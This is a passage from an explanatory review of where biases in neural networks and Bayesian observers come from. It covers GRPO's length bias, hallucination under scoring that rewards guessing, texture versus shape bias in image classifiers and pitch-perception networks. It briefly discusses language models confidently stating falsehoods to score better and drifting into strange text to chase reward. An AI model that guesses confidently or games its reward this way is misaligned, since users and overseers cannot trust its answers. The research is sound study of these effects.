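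The inversion effect is also a drop in accuracy, and the networks' mistakes need not lean in any direction. Face pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in objects such as electrical sockets, is closer to a systematic bias because the error is always to see a face that isn't there. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on different combinations of four tasks: identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. They compared the networks with people's judgments and with magnetic recordings of brain activity. Networks whose training included object categorisation represented the illusory faces more as people do, so training to recognise real faces was not enough on its own to produce this similarity. Here too, changing the task also changes the labels and often the images.

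In July 2026, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel replied in support of the data explanation with *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*. They varied how much experience with faces their networks received. Both the inversion effect and the networks' disadvantage with faces of other groups grew as the networks saw more upright faces of their own group. This resembles human development and shows that the amount of data affects the size of these effects. But "alone" goes too far if it is meant to exclude the objective. Varying the number of faces cannot show what a network with a different task would have learned from the same faces, and in Dobs and colleagues' experiment the face-detecting network had experience with faces but did not show the inversion effect.

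### Longer wrong answers from a division by length

With language models, the objective is sometimes a short formula that can be checked for bias before anyone trains a model. One example is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The method then calculates each answer's advantage:

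advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer's tokens (words and word pieces) more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this division produces a length bias. Suppose that a model writes four answers to a question, two correct and two wrong, and that each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. After the division, the weights are:

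| Answer | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one does. The division therefore favours long answers among wrong ones and short answers among correct ones. It has no effect on a question that the model always gets wrong, because equal rewards make every advantage zero.

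Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. The second division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. They trained a small model with both methods. With GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the rewards began to level off. With Dr. GRPO, the wrong answers stayed much shorter and the model's accuracy did not suffer. Part of the growth in answer length therefore came from GRPO's formula, though many people had taken it as a sign that models were learning to reason for longer. The formula does not explain all of the growth, since answers also lengthened under Dr. GRPO while the rewards were rising.

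This case comes closest in this section to changing the objective while holding the data fixed. For the first update, the questions, answers and rewards can all be the same, and the weights in the table still differ between the two formulas. After that, each model learns from its own answers, so their data diverge too, though only because their objectives differ. A more serious weakness is that Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once. Comparing the training runs cannot separate their effects, so the attribution to the division by length depends on the algebra.

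Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis in *DAPO*. They noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO hardly discouraged because it spread the penalty over so many tokens. Their method divides by the total number of tokens in the whole group, so every token in the group carries the same weight for a given advantage. In their runs too, this kept the length of answers under better control. The reward program stayed the same, so a developer who looked for the bias in the reward or the questions would have missed it.

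### Scoring that rewards guessing

The second case is hallucination, the habit of stating falsehoods with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that it persists partly because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30 percent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero, just as it is for a student taking a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes.

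They propose that a test should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 50 percent, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so the model with the 30 percent guess can expect −0.4 points from answering and should abstain. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and even a guess with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected score of −0.2.

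OpenAI, where several of the paper's authors worked, illustrated the point with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. On accuracy alone, the older model scores two points higher. If each wrong answer loses a point, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. The scoring rule therefore changes which model looks better, but this comparison doesn't show that a scoring rule caused either model's behaviour, because the two differ in many other ways.

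The argument also has a gap, because training does not optimise benchmark scores themselves. Scores can affect a model indirectly, if developers keep the versions that score well, and directly only if the reward in training follows the same rule. Even then, the bias also depends on the data. Kalai and colleagues trace the original errors to pretraining, and argue that a model will tend to make mistakes about facts that appear only once in its training text, such as obscure people's birthdays. On their account, gaps in the data leave the model without the facts, and the scoring determines whether it guesses or abstains.

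Experiments that changed the reward provide a better test. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9 percent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which treated abstaining like an error. The guessing argument predicts this result, which was found in several model families. Some of the bias remained, which is also to be expected, because the new reward makes abstaining worthwhile only when a model's chance of being right is below half, and a model that overestimates its chances will keep answering.

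Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, went after that overestimation. Their model states a confidence q with each answer and receives

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals c, and it then comes to c². The model therefore gains by reporting its confidence honestly and still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Training with this reward made the stated confidence much more accurate without lowering the share of correct answers, whereas ordinary training with a reward for correctness alone made it less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question. The questions used in training were the same under both rewards.

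## The case that the learner's own construction produces the bias

The data and the objective do not fully determine what a network learns, so an investigator who considers only those two will overlook the effects of the learner's construction. A large network has so many weights that very different settings of them can fit the training data about equally well, and those settings may give different answers to new inputs. Which setting training reaches depends on the learner's construction, including how long training runs. The input stage also affects what the network learns, because later layers cannot recover information it discards.

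### Learning speed

In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose that networks are more sensitive to common orientations because training time is limited. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error, learns common features sooner than rare ones, and training stops before the rare ones have caught up. The efficient coding hypothesis attributes the extra sensitivity to scarce resources instead, but they point out that resources are hardly scarce in an artificial network. The networks they tested have no internal noise after training, their inner layers have more units than an image has pixels, and deep networks can memorise millions of examples of random noise.

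The demonstration uses about the simplest network possible, a single table of weights trained to reproduce small patches of photographs. The loss is the squared difference between the patch and the copy. The network could do this perfectly by passing every pixel through unchanged, so neither the objective nor the network's size should make it copy some features worse than others.

Any patch is a sum of fixed patterns of light and dark, called principal components, each present in some strength. The variance L of a component measures how much its strength varies from patch to patch. In photographs, coarse patterns have a high variance and fine detail has a low one. Let s be the fraction of a component's true strength that appears in the copy. The average squared error for that component is L × (1 − s)², and gradient descent follows the slope of this error. With time measured in suitable units,

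rate of change of s = L × (1 − s)

and if s starts at zero, the solution is

s = 1 − exp(−L × t)

At t = 2, the network has learned 86 percent of a component with variance 1 but only 18 percent of a component with variance 0.1. It doesn't learn 86 percent of the second component until t = 20.

If training stops at t = 2, the network has a systematic bias, because the low-variance pattern always comes out at 18 percent of its true strength. More patches with the same statistics would not help, and the loss is lowest when the bias is absent. An optimiser that divided each component's step by the component's variance would remove the bias, because all the components would then grow at the same speed, even with the same patches and the same loss. The optimiser and the stopping time therefore cause some patterns to come out too weak, and the data determine which ones.

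A common feature does not always have high variance. If a feature is either present or absent, and is present with probability p, its variance is p × (1 − p). This is close to p for rare features, but it falls to zero for a feature present in every image. Gradient descent therefore favours features that are frequent but not constant.

The architecture also affects the size of the bias. With two layers of weights instead of one, the equation becomes

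rate of change of s = 2 × L × s × (1 − s)

so a component grows very slowly while s is small. If both components start at 1 percent, the high-variance one has reached 97 percent at t = 4 and the low-variance one has reached 2 percent. A single layer would have learned about a third of the low-variance component by then. The extra layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, since two successive tables of weights are equivalent to one, yet it makes the bias much larger.

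Benjamin and colleagues show that a network trained to predict labels never learns a component that carries no information about them, however common the component is. A bias toward common features could therefore come from their usefulness rather than their frequency, because common features usually give a network more information about the labels in total. To separate frequency from usefulness, the researchers trained a three-layer network to sort images of stripes into 60 bins by orientation. Some orientations were more common than others, but the researchers deleted more of the labels for the common ones so that the labels for every orientation carried the same total information. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations.

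The exact equations hold only for networks without nonlinear units, and they assume very small initial weights. In an ordinary deep network, nobody can yet calculate precisely which features gradient descent will learn first. The account still predicts that the bias will shrink with further training, which fits the late decline of the orientation bias in Henderson and Serences's networks.

### Pitch networks with altered ears

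The input stage is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can replace it and retrain everything behind it. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, did this for the perception of pitch. The sound wave of a sung or bowed note repeats at a fundamental frequency, say 200 times a second, and contains tones called harmonics at multiples of that frequency (400, 600, 800 and so on). The researchers trained networks to identify the fundamental frequency of 50-millisecond clips of speech and music in background noise. Each clip first passed through a detailed simulation of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates frequencies, and of the auditory nerve. They kept the ten best-performing of 400 architectures.

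These networks were never fitted to human answers, but they reproduced the main results of five classic experiments on human listeners. One result is a systematic error. If an experimenter shifts every second harmonic of a tone by a quarter of a cycle, the sound wave has twice as many peaks but the same fundamental frequency. People then hear the tone an octave too high, but only if it contains no low-numbered harmonics. The networks made the same mistake under the same condition. Like people, they also distinguished pitches far better when the low-numbered harmonics were present.

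The researchers then retrained the ten networks with either the simulated ear or the training sounds altered:

| What changed | Effect on the human-like traits |
|---|---|
| Nerve timing made less precise | Pitch discrimination became worse, especially for loud tones, and answers to the shifted-harmonic tones became less human |
| Cochlear filters made twice as wide, twice as narrow or evenly spaced | Most traits hardly changed |
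| Simulated cochlea replaced by filters learned in training | The octave error disappeared, and the networks could make little use of high-numbered harmonics |
| Low frequencies weakened in the training sounds | The advantage of low-numbered harmonics shrank |
| Artificial training tones with most of their energy at high frequencies | The advantage reversed, so that high-numbered harmonics gave better discrimination |
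| No background noise in training | The networks seemed to ignore high-numbered harmonics, and had trouble identifying a fundamental frequency that was missing from the sound |

The advantage of low-numbered harmonics seems to come mainly from speech and music, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. Textbooks usually attribute it to the cochlea, whose filters are wider at high frequencies and so separate the low-numbered harmonics of a note but blur the high-numbered ones together. The retrained networks are evidence against that explanation, because the advantage survived every change of filter width and reversed when the training sounds changed but the simulated cochlea stayed the same.

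The octave error depended on both the ear and the training sounds. It disappeared when the networks learned their own filters, and networks trained without noise also gave less human-like answers to the shifted-harmonic tones. Noise in training probably matters because it sometimes masks the low-numbered harmonics, so the network also learns to use the high-numbered ones and can then be misled by them.

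Oxenham (2023), in *Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch*, disputes the result about filter width. Pitch perception does change in people whose cochlear filters are widened by hearing loss, as often happens, and it also differs in some animals with wider filters than humans. He suggests that the networks behave differently because they have complete access to the timing of the simulated nerve signals, which contains far more information about pitch than average firing rates do. A network with such precise timing may not need sharp filters, but a brain that cannot use the timing would. He also notes that the tests covered fundamental frequencies only from 100 to 300 Hz, less than two of the more than seven octaves used in music. The objection does not undermine the findings about the effects of the training sounds, but it shows that retraining with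 one part of the ear changed can make that part look unimportant merely because the rest of the learner compensates for it.

### Texture against shape

Researchers have blamed all three sources for one bias in image classifiers. Most of the classifiers in question are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, which slide small filters across an image and combine the results over many layers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether such networks recognise an object by its shape or by its surface. They used a technique called style transfer to give the shape of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories. The shape bias is then

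shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

where answers that match neither category are left out. For human observers the shape bias was 96 percent. For ResNet-50, a standard CNN trained on the ImageNet photographs, it was 22 percent.

The small filters suggested that the architecture caused the bias. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but made the textures useless for naming the object. The same architecture, trained on these images, had a shape bias of 81 percent. They also trained networks that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, such a network had the correct category among its five best guesses 70 percent of the time, but on the repainted images only 10 percent. So a network can do well on ImageNet by learning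 only local detail. The retraining shows that a CNN can learn to use shape when texture is useless, but it does not explain why the network came to rely on texture in ordinary photographs, where both cues are useful.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) varied the data, the objective and the architecture in turn to find the source of texture bias in CNNs. They first tested whether shape is harder for a CNN to learn than texture. In one set of images, a large letter was made up of many copies of a different small letter, so that shape and texture differed only in scale. Two CNNs learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. They then examined random cropping, which developers usually regard as a technicality. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as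 little as 8 percent of its area, and enlarges it, so the network may see a dog's fur but not its outline. When they cut from the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent.

Their other changes had effects of very different sizes. The table gives each result for ResNet-50 as a percentage, before and after the change:

| What changed | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
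|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion, blur and noise added to the training images | 11.7 → 20.1 | 48.4 → 35.5 | 19.5 → 36.1 |
| The same, with larger crops, stronger distortion and longer training | 11.7 → 38.3 | 48.4 → 23.3 | 19.5 → 62.2 |
| Objective: work out how far an image has been turned, instead of naming the object | 13.5 → 14.2 | 48.2 → 29.8 | 21.9 → 32.3 |
| Architecture: attention (which weights parts of the image by their content) in place of convolution | 14.4 → 12.8 | 47.7 → 50.7 | 23.2 → 20.2 |

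To test the effect of the objective, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, then kept the resulting layers and trained only a final classifier to name objects. One of these objectives, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to versions of the same photograph that have been cropped, blurred and colour-distorted in different ways. It gave a shape bias of 37 percent, but when they applied the same distortions to ordinary training, the shape bias was 40 percent. Without that control, they would have attributed a large effect of the images to the objective.

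They concluded that the statistics of the training data matter most, with smaller effects from the objective and architecture. Cropping and blurring change which inputs occur in training, so it is fair to count them as data, but they are part of the training program, and someone who inspected only the stored photographs would miss them. The network with the highest shape bias was also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, naming 71.1 percent correctly, compared with 76.6 percent after standard training.

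### The challenge to the texture bias itself

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the existence of the bias rather than its source. They object that the cue-conflict images favour texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, and it carries over fragments of the shape of the object that supplied the texture. The human volunteers, by contrast, answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. Burgert and colleagues also distinguish which cue determines a network's answer when two cues conflict from how much the network relies on each cue in ordinary images.

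They measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time in 800 photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for an object's overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for the shape of its parts. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that spares strong edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The figures are the percentage of normal accuracy that remained:

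| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| EfficientNet, another CNN | 87 | 24 | 89 |

On this evidence, CNNs rely mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. Modern training, with more varied image distortions and a longer schedule, more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained when local shape was disrupted, without changing its architecture. But EfficientNet remained as vulnerable as the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that better training alone does not guarantee human-like behaviour, and that architecture or limited capacity may still contribute. ResNet-50 relied more on colour when they trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on aerial and satellite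 images, where many categories, such as fields, have a typical surface but no typical outline.

Other work changed the order of training. Newborns' vision is blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour, and it improves over years. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) turned decades of measurements of this development into a training schedule. Models that followed the schedule relied on shape more than any previously reported models, and handled distorted images better. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applied similar schedules for colour, sharpness and continuity over time to models that learn from videos without labels. Each schedule alone made the models more robust, so the benefit of starting with infant-like vision does not depend on training with object labels.

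This could count as a change of data or of construction. It changes the training distribution by making blurred and faded images more common, and Hermann and colleagues had already found that blur and colour distortion increase the shape bias. But it also puts the blurred images first, and order can change without changing how often each kind of image appears. Training a second network on the same images in random order would separate the two effects, because any difference between the two networks would be due to the order.

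### Where the dispute stands

Two papers from 2026 focus on problems with the measurements. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often cannot recognise the textures in the cue-conflict images, and that CNNs free to choose among all their categories named the shape only 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent of the time. They also object to expressing the bias as a ratio, because a network that gives 8 percent shape answers and 2 percent texture answers has the same shape bias as one that gives 80 and 20. The ratio can also rise just because a network gets worse at recognising textures.

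The ratio is misleading in one of Hermann and colleagues' comparisons. Training ResNet-50 to judge rotation raised its shape bias by ten points, but its shape answers increased by less than one point, so nearly all of the objective's apparent effect came from lost texture answers. The evidence that their strongest changes to the training images had an effect is much stronger, since shape answers more than tripled. This strengthens their conclusion that the images matter more than the objective, at least for the objectives they tried.

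Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied directly to Burgert and colleagues in July 2026. Shuffling squares may simply do more damage than smoothing surfaces, in which case a larger drop in accuracy does not prove greater reliance on shape. To put different distortions on one scale, they described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and measured how clearly these features separate the 16 categories:

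degradation = 1 − (separation after distortion ÷ separation before)

Separation here is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The study weakened texture by blurring images and disrupted shape by bending them smoothly. It did not shuffle them, because shuffling creates false edges and mixes the object with its background. At equal degradation, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture after all.

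This matching is an improvement, but it works only if the chosen features fairly measure the information lost. Blurring also damages shape. By one of Jiang and colleagues' own measures of shape, based on the edges in an image, blurred images kept only 57 percent of the original structure. The damage to shape may therefore explain some of the accuracy that the networks lost under blurring.

So whether CNNs rely more on texture or on shape remains open, and the answer depends on how each cue is removed. Researchers agree more about where these biases come from. Changing the training images or schedule can greatly change how much a network relies on each cue, even when its architecture stays the same, so it is hard to argue that convolution forces a texture bias. The role of architecture is less certain. Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers, which use attention instead of convolution,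 generally kept more accuracy than CNNs under both distortions, but the results of earlier comparisons depended strongly on how the networks were trained.

### Construction as a choice among regularities

A network's construction can sometimes produce a bias on its own. When Benjamin and colleagues trained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, the networks became more sensitive to diagonal lines but kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical ones, even though these were no longer the common orientations. The researchers traced a bias of this kind to layers that summarise overlapping square regions of the image. These layers favour the directions of the pixel grid whatever the photographs contain.

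Someone who blames the data can reply that most of the other cases are different, because construction only determines which regularity in the data a network learns. Gradient descent favours common features, but which features are common depends on the data. Benjamin and colleagues confirmed this with colour, which is unrelated to the pixel grid. When they shifted every hue in ImageNet by a quarter of the colour wheel and retrained a network, the hues to which it was most sensitive shifted too. The simulated ear made the octave error possible by preserving the timing of peaks in the sound wave, but that timing misleads a network only because it is a good indicator of pitch in ordinary speech and music. Similarly, a CNN can use fur to recognise dogs only if the dogs in its training photographs have recognisable fur.

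The reply explains where the content of a bias comes from, but when the data contain more than one useful regularity, the learner's construction still affects which one it uses. In ImageNet, for example, an object's outline and its surface both help to identify it, and even a complete inventory of the photographs would not be enough to tell which cue a particular network will use.

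## Whether outputs alone can separate data from objective

Companies may not publish a model's training data or reward, so investigators often have only its answers to work with. They then have to infer the cause of its errors from the errors alone. This often fails, because making an input more common in training can change the answers in exactly the same way as penalizing errors on it more heavily. Extra measurements can sometimes distinguish the two causes, but only under assumptions that the answers cannot confirm.

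### Trading frequency against cost

Acerbi and colleagues give the basic result for the Bayesian observer. After taking a measurement, the observer chooses the estimate with the lowest value of

sum over all possible true values of (likelihood × prior × loss)

The observer's answers depend only on the product of the prior, the likelihood and the loss. Multiplying each of the three by its own function of the true value therefore leaves the answers unchanged, as long as the three functions multiply to the same constant at every true value.

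The blurred contours show how this works. Suppose the only possible answers are "vertical" and "leaning". One observer expects 80 percent of contours to be vertical and loses 1 point for either mistake. Another expects equal numbers of each, but loses 4 points for calling a vertical contour leaning and 1 point for the reverse. For a contour so blurred that it fits both descriptions equally well, the expected losses are:

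| Observer | Answering "vertical" | Answering "leaning" |
|---|---|---|
| Expects 80 percent vertical, equal penalties | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expects 50 percent vertical, unequal penalties | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The second row is 2.5 times the first, so both observers answer "vertical". They also agree on partly blurred images, since both switch to "leaning" once the evidence for it is stronger than four to one. It is therefore impossible to tell these observers apart by their answers to any set of images, sharp or blurred.

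For any true value, the probabilities of all possible measurements must add up to one, so an observer's likelihood cannot be rescaled to offset a change in its prior or loss. A change in the loss can still offset a change in the prior and leave the outputs the same. This is the only such ambiguity that remains, but it is also the one that matters most for separating data from objective.

Training allows the same trade. Developers sometimes make certain examples count for more than others, and the average training loss is then

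sum over kinds of example of (frequency × weight × loss)

where the weight is how much each example counts. An example with a weight of w has the same effect on this sum as w copies with a weight of 1. Suppose that 90 percent of a collection of photographs show dogs, 10 percent show wolves, and each wolf counts nine times. Dogs then contribute 0.9 times their average loss, and so do wolves. The total is 1.8 times what a balanced collection of the same photographs would give, whatever the state of the network. The factor of 1.8 lengthens each step of gradient descent, as a higher learning rate would, but it doesn't change which networks have a lower loss than others.

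This equivalence holds on average, but a real training run is noisier. A random batch of 100 photographs contains about 10 wolves if it comes from the lopsided collection and about 50 if it comes from the balanced one. With fewer wolves, the computer's estimate of the slope for wolves is more than twice as noisy, although the noise matters less when the steps are small. How the developer balances the collection also matters. Including each wolf photograph nine times is equivalent to giving it a weight of nine, but taking new photographs would also add wolves that were not in the original collection.

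Even the length bias of GRPO, one of the clearest cases of a bias produced by an objective, could be reproduced by changing the data. Instead of dividing each answer's loss by its length, a developer could keep every token of a 100-token answer and randomly discard nine tenths of the tokens of a 1,000-token one before training. The average update would be the same, apart from its overall size. The resulting model would look much the same, so attributing the bias to the objective requires knowing which objective was used.

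Suppose a network is trained on the lopsided collection without weighting the examples, and it too often mistakes wolves for dogs. One can say that the data contain too few wolves or that the objective gives each wolf too little weight, and both explanations are equally true. Changing either the data or the objective would correct the imbalance. An investigator who knows the training procedure can predict the effect of each change, but there is no further fact about which one addresses the real cause.

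### A habit from the base model or from the reward

Language models that learn by reward have a trade-off of their own. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was when this stage of training began. Without the penalty, the model might chase reward by writing strange text that happens to score well. For each request, training then tries to maximise

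average reward − β × average of log(new probability ÷ base probability)

where both averages are over the new model's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain, which means that reward − β × log(new probability ÷ base probability) must be the same for every answer. It follows that

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

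with the probabilities then scaled to add up to one. The base model has the role that a prior has for the Bayesian observer, and the exponential of the reward has the role of the likelihood.

Suppose the base model uses a pet word in 1 percent of its answers to some request, and answers containing the word receive 0.3 more reward than the rest. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the word by exp(3), or about 20. The odds rise from 1/99 to about 20/99, which puts the word in about 17 percent of answers. A different base model might already have used the word in 17 percent of its answers, and if the reward doesn't depend on the word, training leaves that rate unchanged. In a mixed case, a word that starts at 5 percent and has a reward advantage of 0.135 also ends at about 17 percent. An investigator therefore can't determine from the word's frequency in the finished model alone how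 much of the habit came from the reward.

Training the models again with a different penalty separates these cases:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Starts at 1 percent, reward advantage 0.3 | Starts at 17 percent, no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 percent | 17 percent |
| 0.1 | 17 percent | 17 percent |
| 0.3 | 2.7 percent | 17 percent |
| 1 | 1.3 percent | 17 percent |

A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its base, so a habit that came from the reward shrinks, while an inherited one stays the same. Two values of β are enough to measure both contributions, because

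log odds of the habit = log odds in the base model + reward advantage ÷ β

This is a straight line when plotted against 1/β. Its slope is the reward advantage, and its height at 1/β = 0, where the penalty is infinitely strong, gives the habit's odds in the base model.

The method assumes that each training run gets close to the maximum. A run that stops early amplifies the habit less than the formula predicts, and runs with different penalties may stop at different distances from their maxima. A rare habit is especially likely to fall short, because the model has to produce the word before training can reward it. The formula also applies to each request separately. If the word earns extra reward in answers about cooking but not in answers about tax, the investigator has to fit a separate line for each topic, because a single line through the overall rate would give the wrong slope.

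An investigator who can query the base model doesn't need to retrain anything. Counting how often the word appears in its answers gives the starting odds, and comparing these with the finished model's odds gives the reward advantage divided by β. An advantage of 0.3 with β at 0.1 has the same effect as an advantage of 0.6 with β at 0.2, so the investigator still needs to know β to find the advantage. Retraining and querying the base model both require more than the finished model's outputs, and neither explains why the reward favours the word.

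### What a change of noise can reveal

For perceptual biases, an investigator can sometimes break a tie without retraining anything, by making the stimulus harder or easier to see. Consider an observer that expects slow speeds. Its prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and its loss is the squared error. A second, cautious observer has a flat prior but finds overestimates just over five times as costly as underestimates of the same size. The cautious observer does best by answering low enough that the true speed has only a 16 percent chance of being lower still. With bell-shaped noise, that point is one standard deviation below the measurement. The answers are therefore

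slow-speed observer: measurement ÷ (1 + noise²)

cautious observer: measurement − noise

where "noise" is the standard deviation of the measurement. If the noise is 1 and the measurement is 2, both answer 1, and an investigator with only this result could not choose between them. Changing either number separates them:

| Noise | Measurement | Slow-speed observer | Cautious observer |
|---|---|---|---|
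| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

An investigator cannot see the observer's internal measurement but does not need it, because both rules are linear. An observer's average answer to a pattern therefore follows the same formula, with the true speed in place of the measurement.

Testing many speeds at one level of noise is not enough if the investigator doesn't know the shape of the prior, though the second row might suggest otherwise. Suppose the slow-speed observer's prior falls off exponentially, so that speeds become 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit. Well away from zero, its best answer under squared error is the measurement minus the square of the noise level. At a noise level of 1, the cautious observer gives the same answer to every such measurement, so both would answer 9 to a measurement of 10. At a noise level of 2, the slow-speed observer would answer 6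 and the cautious observer 8. The prior's effect grows with the variance of the noise, while the cautious observer's margin grows with its standard deviation, so the investigator can tell the two apart only by changing the noise.

Wei and Hahn give a general version of this result. An investigator who knows the loss can in principle recover both the prior and the encoding from behaviour. If the loss is unknown, the investigator also needs answers at several noise levels to separate the loss from the prior, and can vary either the noise in the stimulus or the noise inside the observer. The theory covers tasks in which people estimate a value or choose between two options, and Wei and Hahn tested it with simulations and on published behavioural data. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* gives a similar guarantee in reply to the pessimism of much earlier research.

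But some pairs of observers give the same answers at every noise level. The two observers who judged contours agreed at every degree of blur because the difference in their penalties exactly offset the difference in their expectations. The slow-speed observer with the bell-shaped prior has a similar counterpart, with a flat prior and a loss equal to the squared error multiplied by a bell curve centred on zero, so mistakes on fast patterns count for little. The two give the same answers whatever the measurement and the noise. To rule out the counterpart, an investigator has to assume something about the loss, usually that it depends only on the distance between the estimate and the truth. Acerbi and colleagues make this assumption in their models, measuring the distance on an internal scale. It is often reasonable in a laboratory, but it would be a poor description of someone crossing a road,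 for whom misjudging a fast car is much worse than misjudging a slow one.

The size of the change in noise matters too. When the noise is small, the attraction and repulsion in Hahn and Wei's decomposition of bias both grow in proportion to the noise variance. A small change in noise scales both equally, so a different prior can still make up for a different exponent in the loss. An asymmetric loss is easier to detect because its effect grows with the standard deviation rather than the variance.

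### How well this works with limited data

A guarantee in principle assumes unlimited data, but an experiment may have only a few dozen trials per person. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) tested what an investigator could recover from samples of that size. They considered estimates and also movements, such as throwing something at a target. People may throw short because they expect nearer targets, would rather undershoot than overshoot, or find long throws more effortful. Inferring the prior and the cost (their word for the loss) from a person's responses requires computing the best response for a very large number of possible priors and costs. They trained a small neural network to do this quickly, using each cost function as its training loss.

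In one simulation, the penalty for overshooting was about two and a half times the penalty for undershooting, and the simulated person threw short. The fitted prior and the fitted penalty were strongly correlated, because the data were compatible with either a low prior and a small penalty for overshooting or a higher prior and a larger penalty. Across 100 simulated data sets, fixing either one at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate. Straub and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they checked a related case against an exact mathematical solution, so their neural network did not cause it.

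As a remedy, they simulated varying how clearly the person could see the target. The cost included effort, which increased with the square of the response. This effort cost shortens responses by the same proportion however clear the target is, whereas a prior biases them more as the target becomes less clear. With 45 trials at each of two levels of uncertainty, they recovered both the prior and the cost of effort with good precision. With 90 trials at either level alone, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated. Since the total number of trials was the same, the improvement came from using two levels of uncertainty.

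Results from real people depend on the task. One person who threw bean bags at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 metres away overshot the near ones and undershot the far ones. The fitted prior was centred close to the true average distance whichever cost function Straub and colleagues assumed. When another person had to produce forces of a given strength, the fitted prior depended heavily on the assumed cost function. Data from a third person, who slid a virtual puck, could not be used to distinguish the cost functions.

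In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) later analysed a variety of published experiments. They found that an asymmetric cost, usually one that included effort, always described people's behaviour better than squared error. In most of the tasks, people's priors matched the distribution of stimuli well. Researchers usually assume squared error because it makes the mathematics easy, but this analysis suggests that the assumption can lead them to attribute a bias to the prior when it comes from the cost. The risk may be smaller in purely perceptual tasks, where a response takes little effort.

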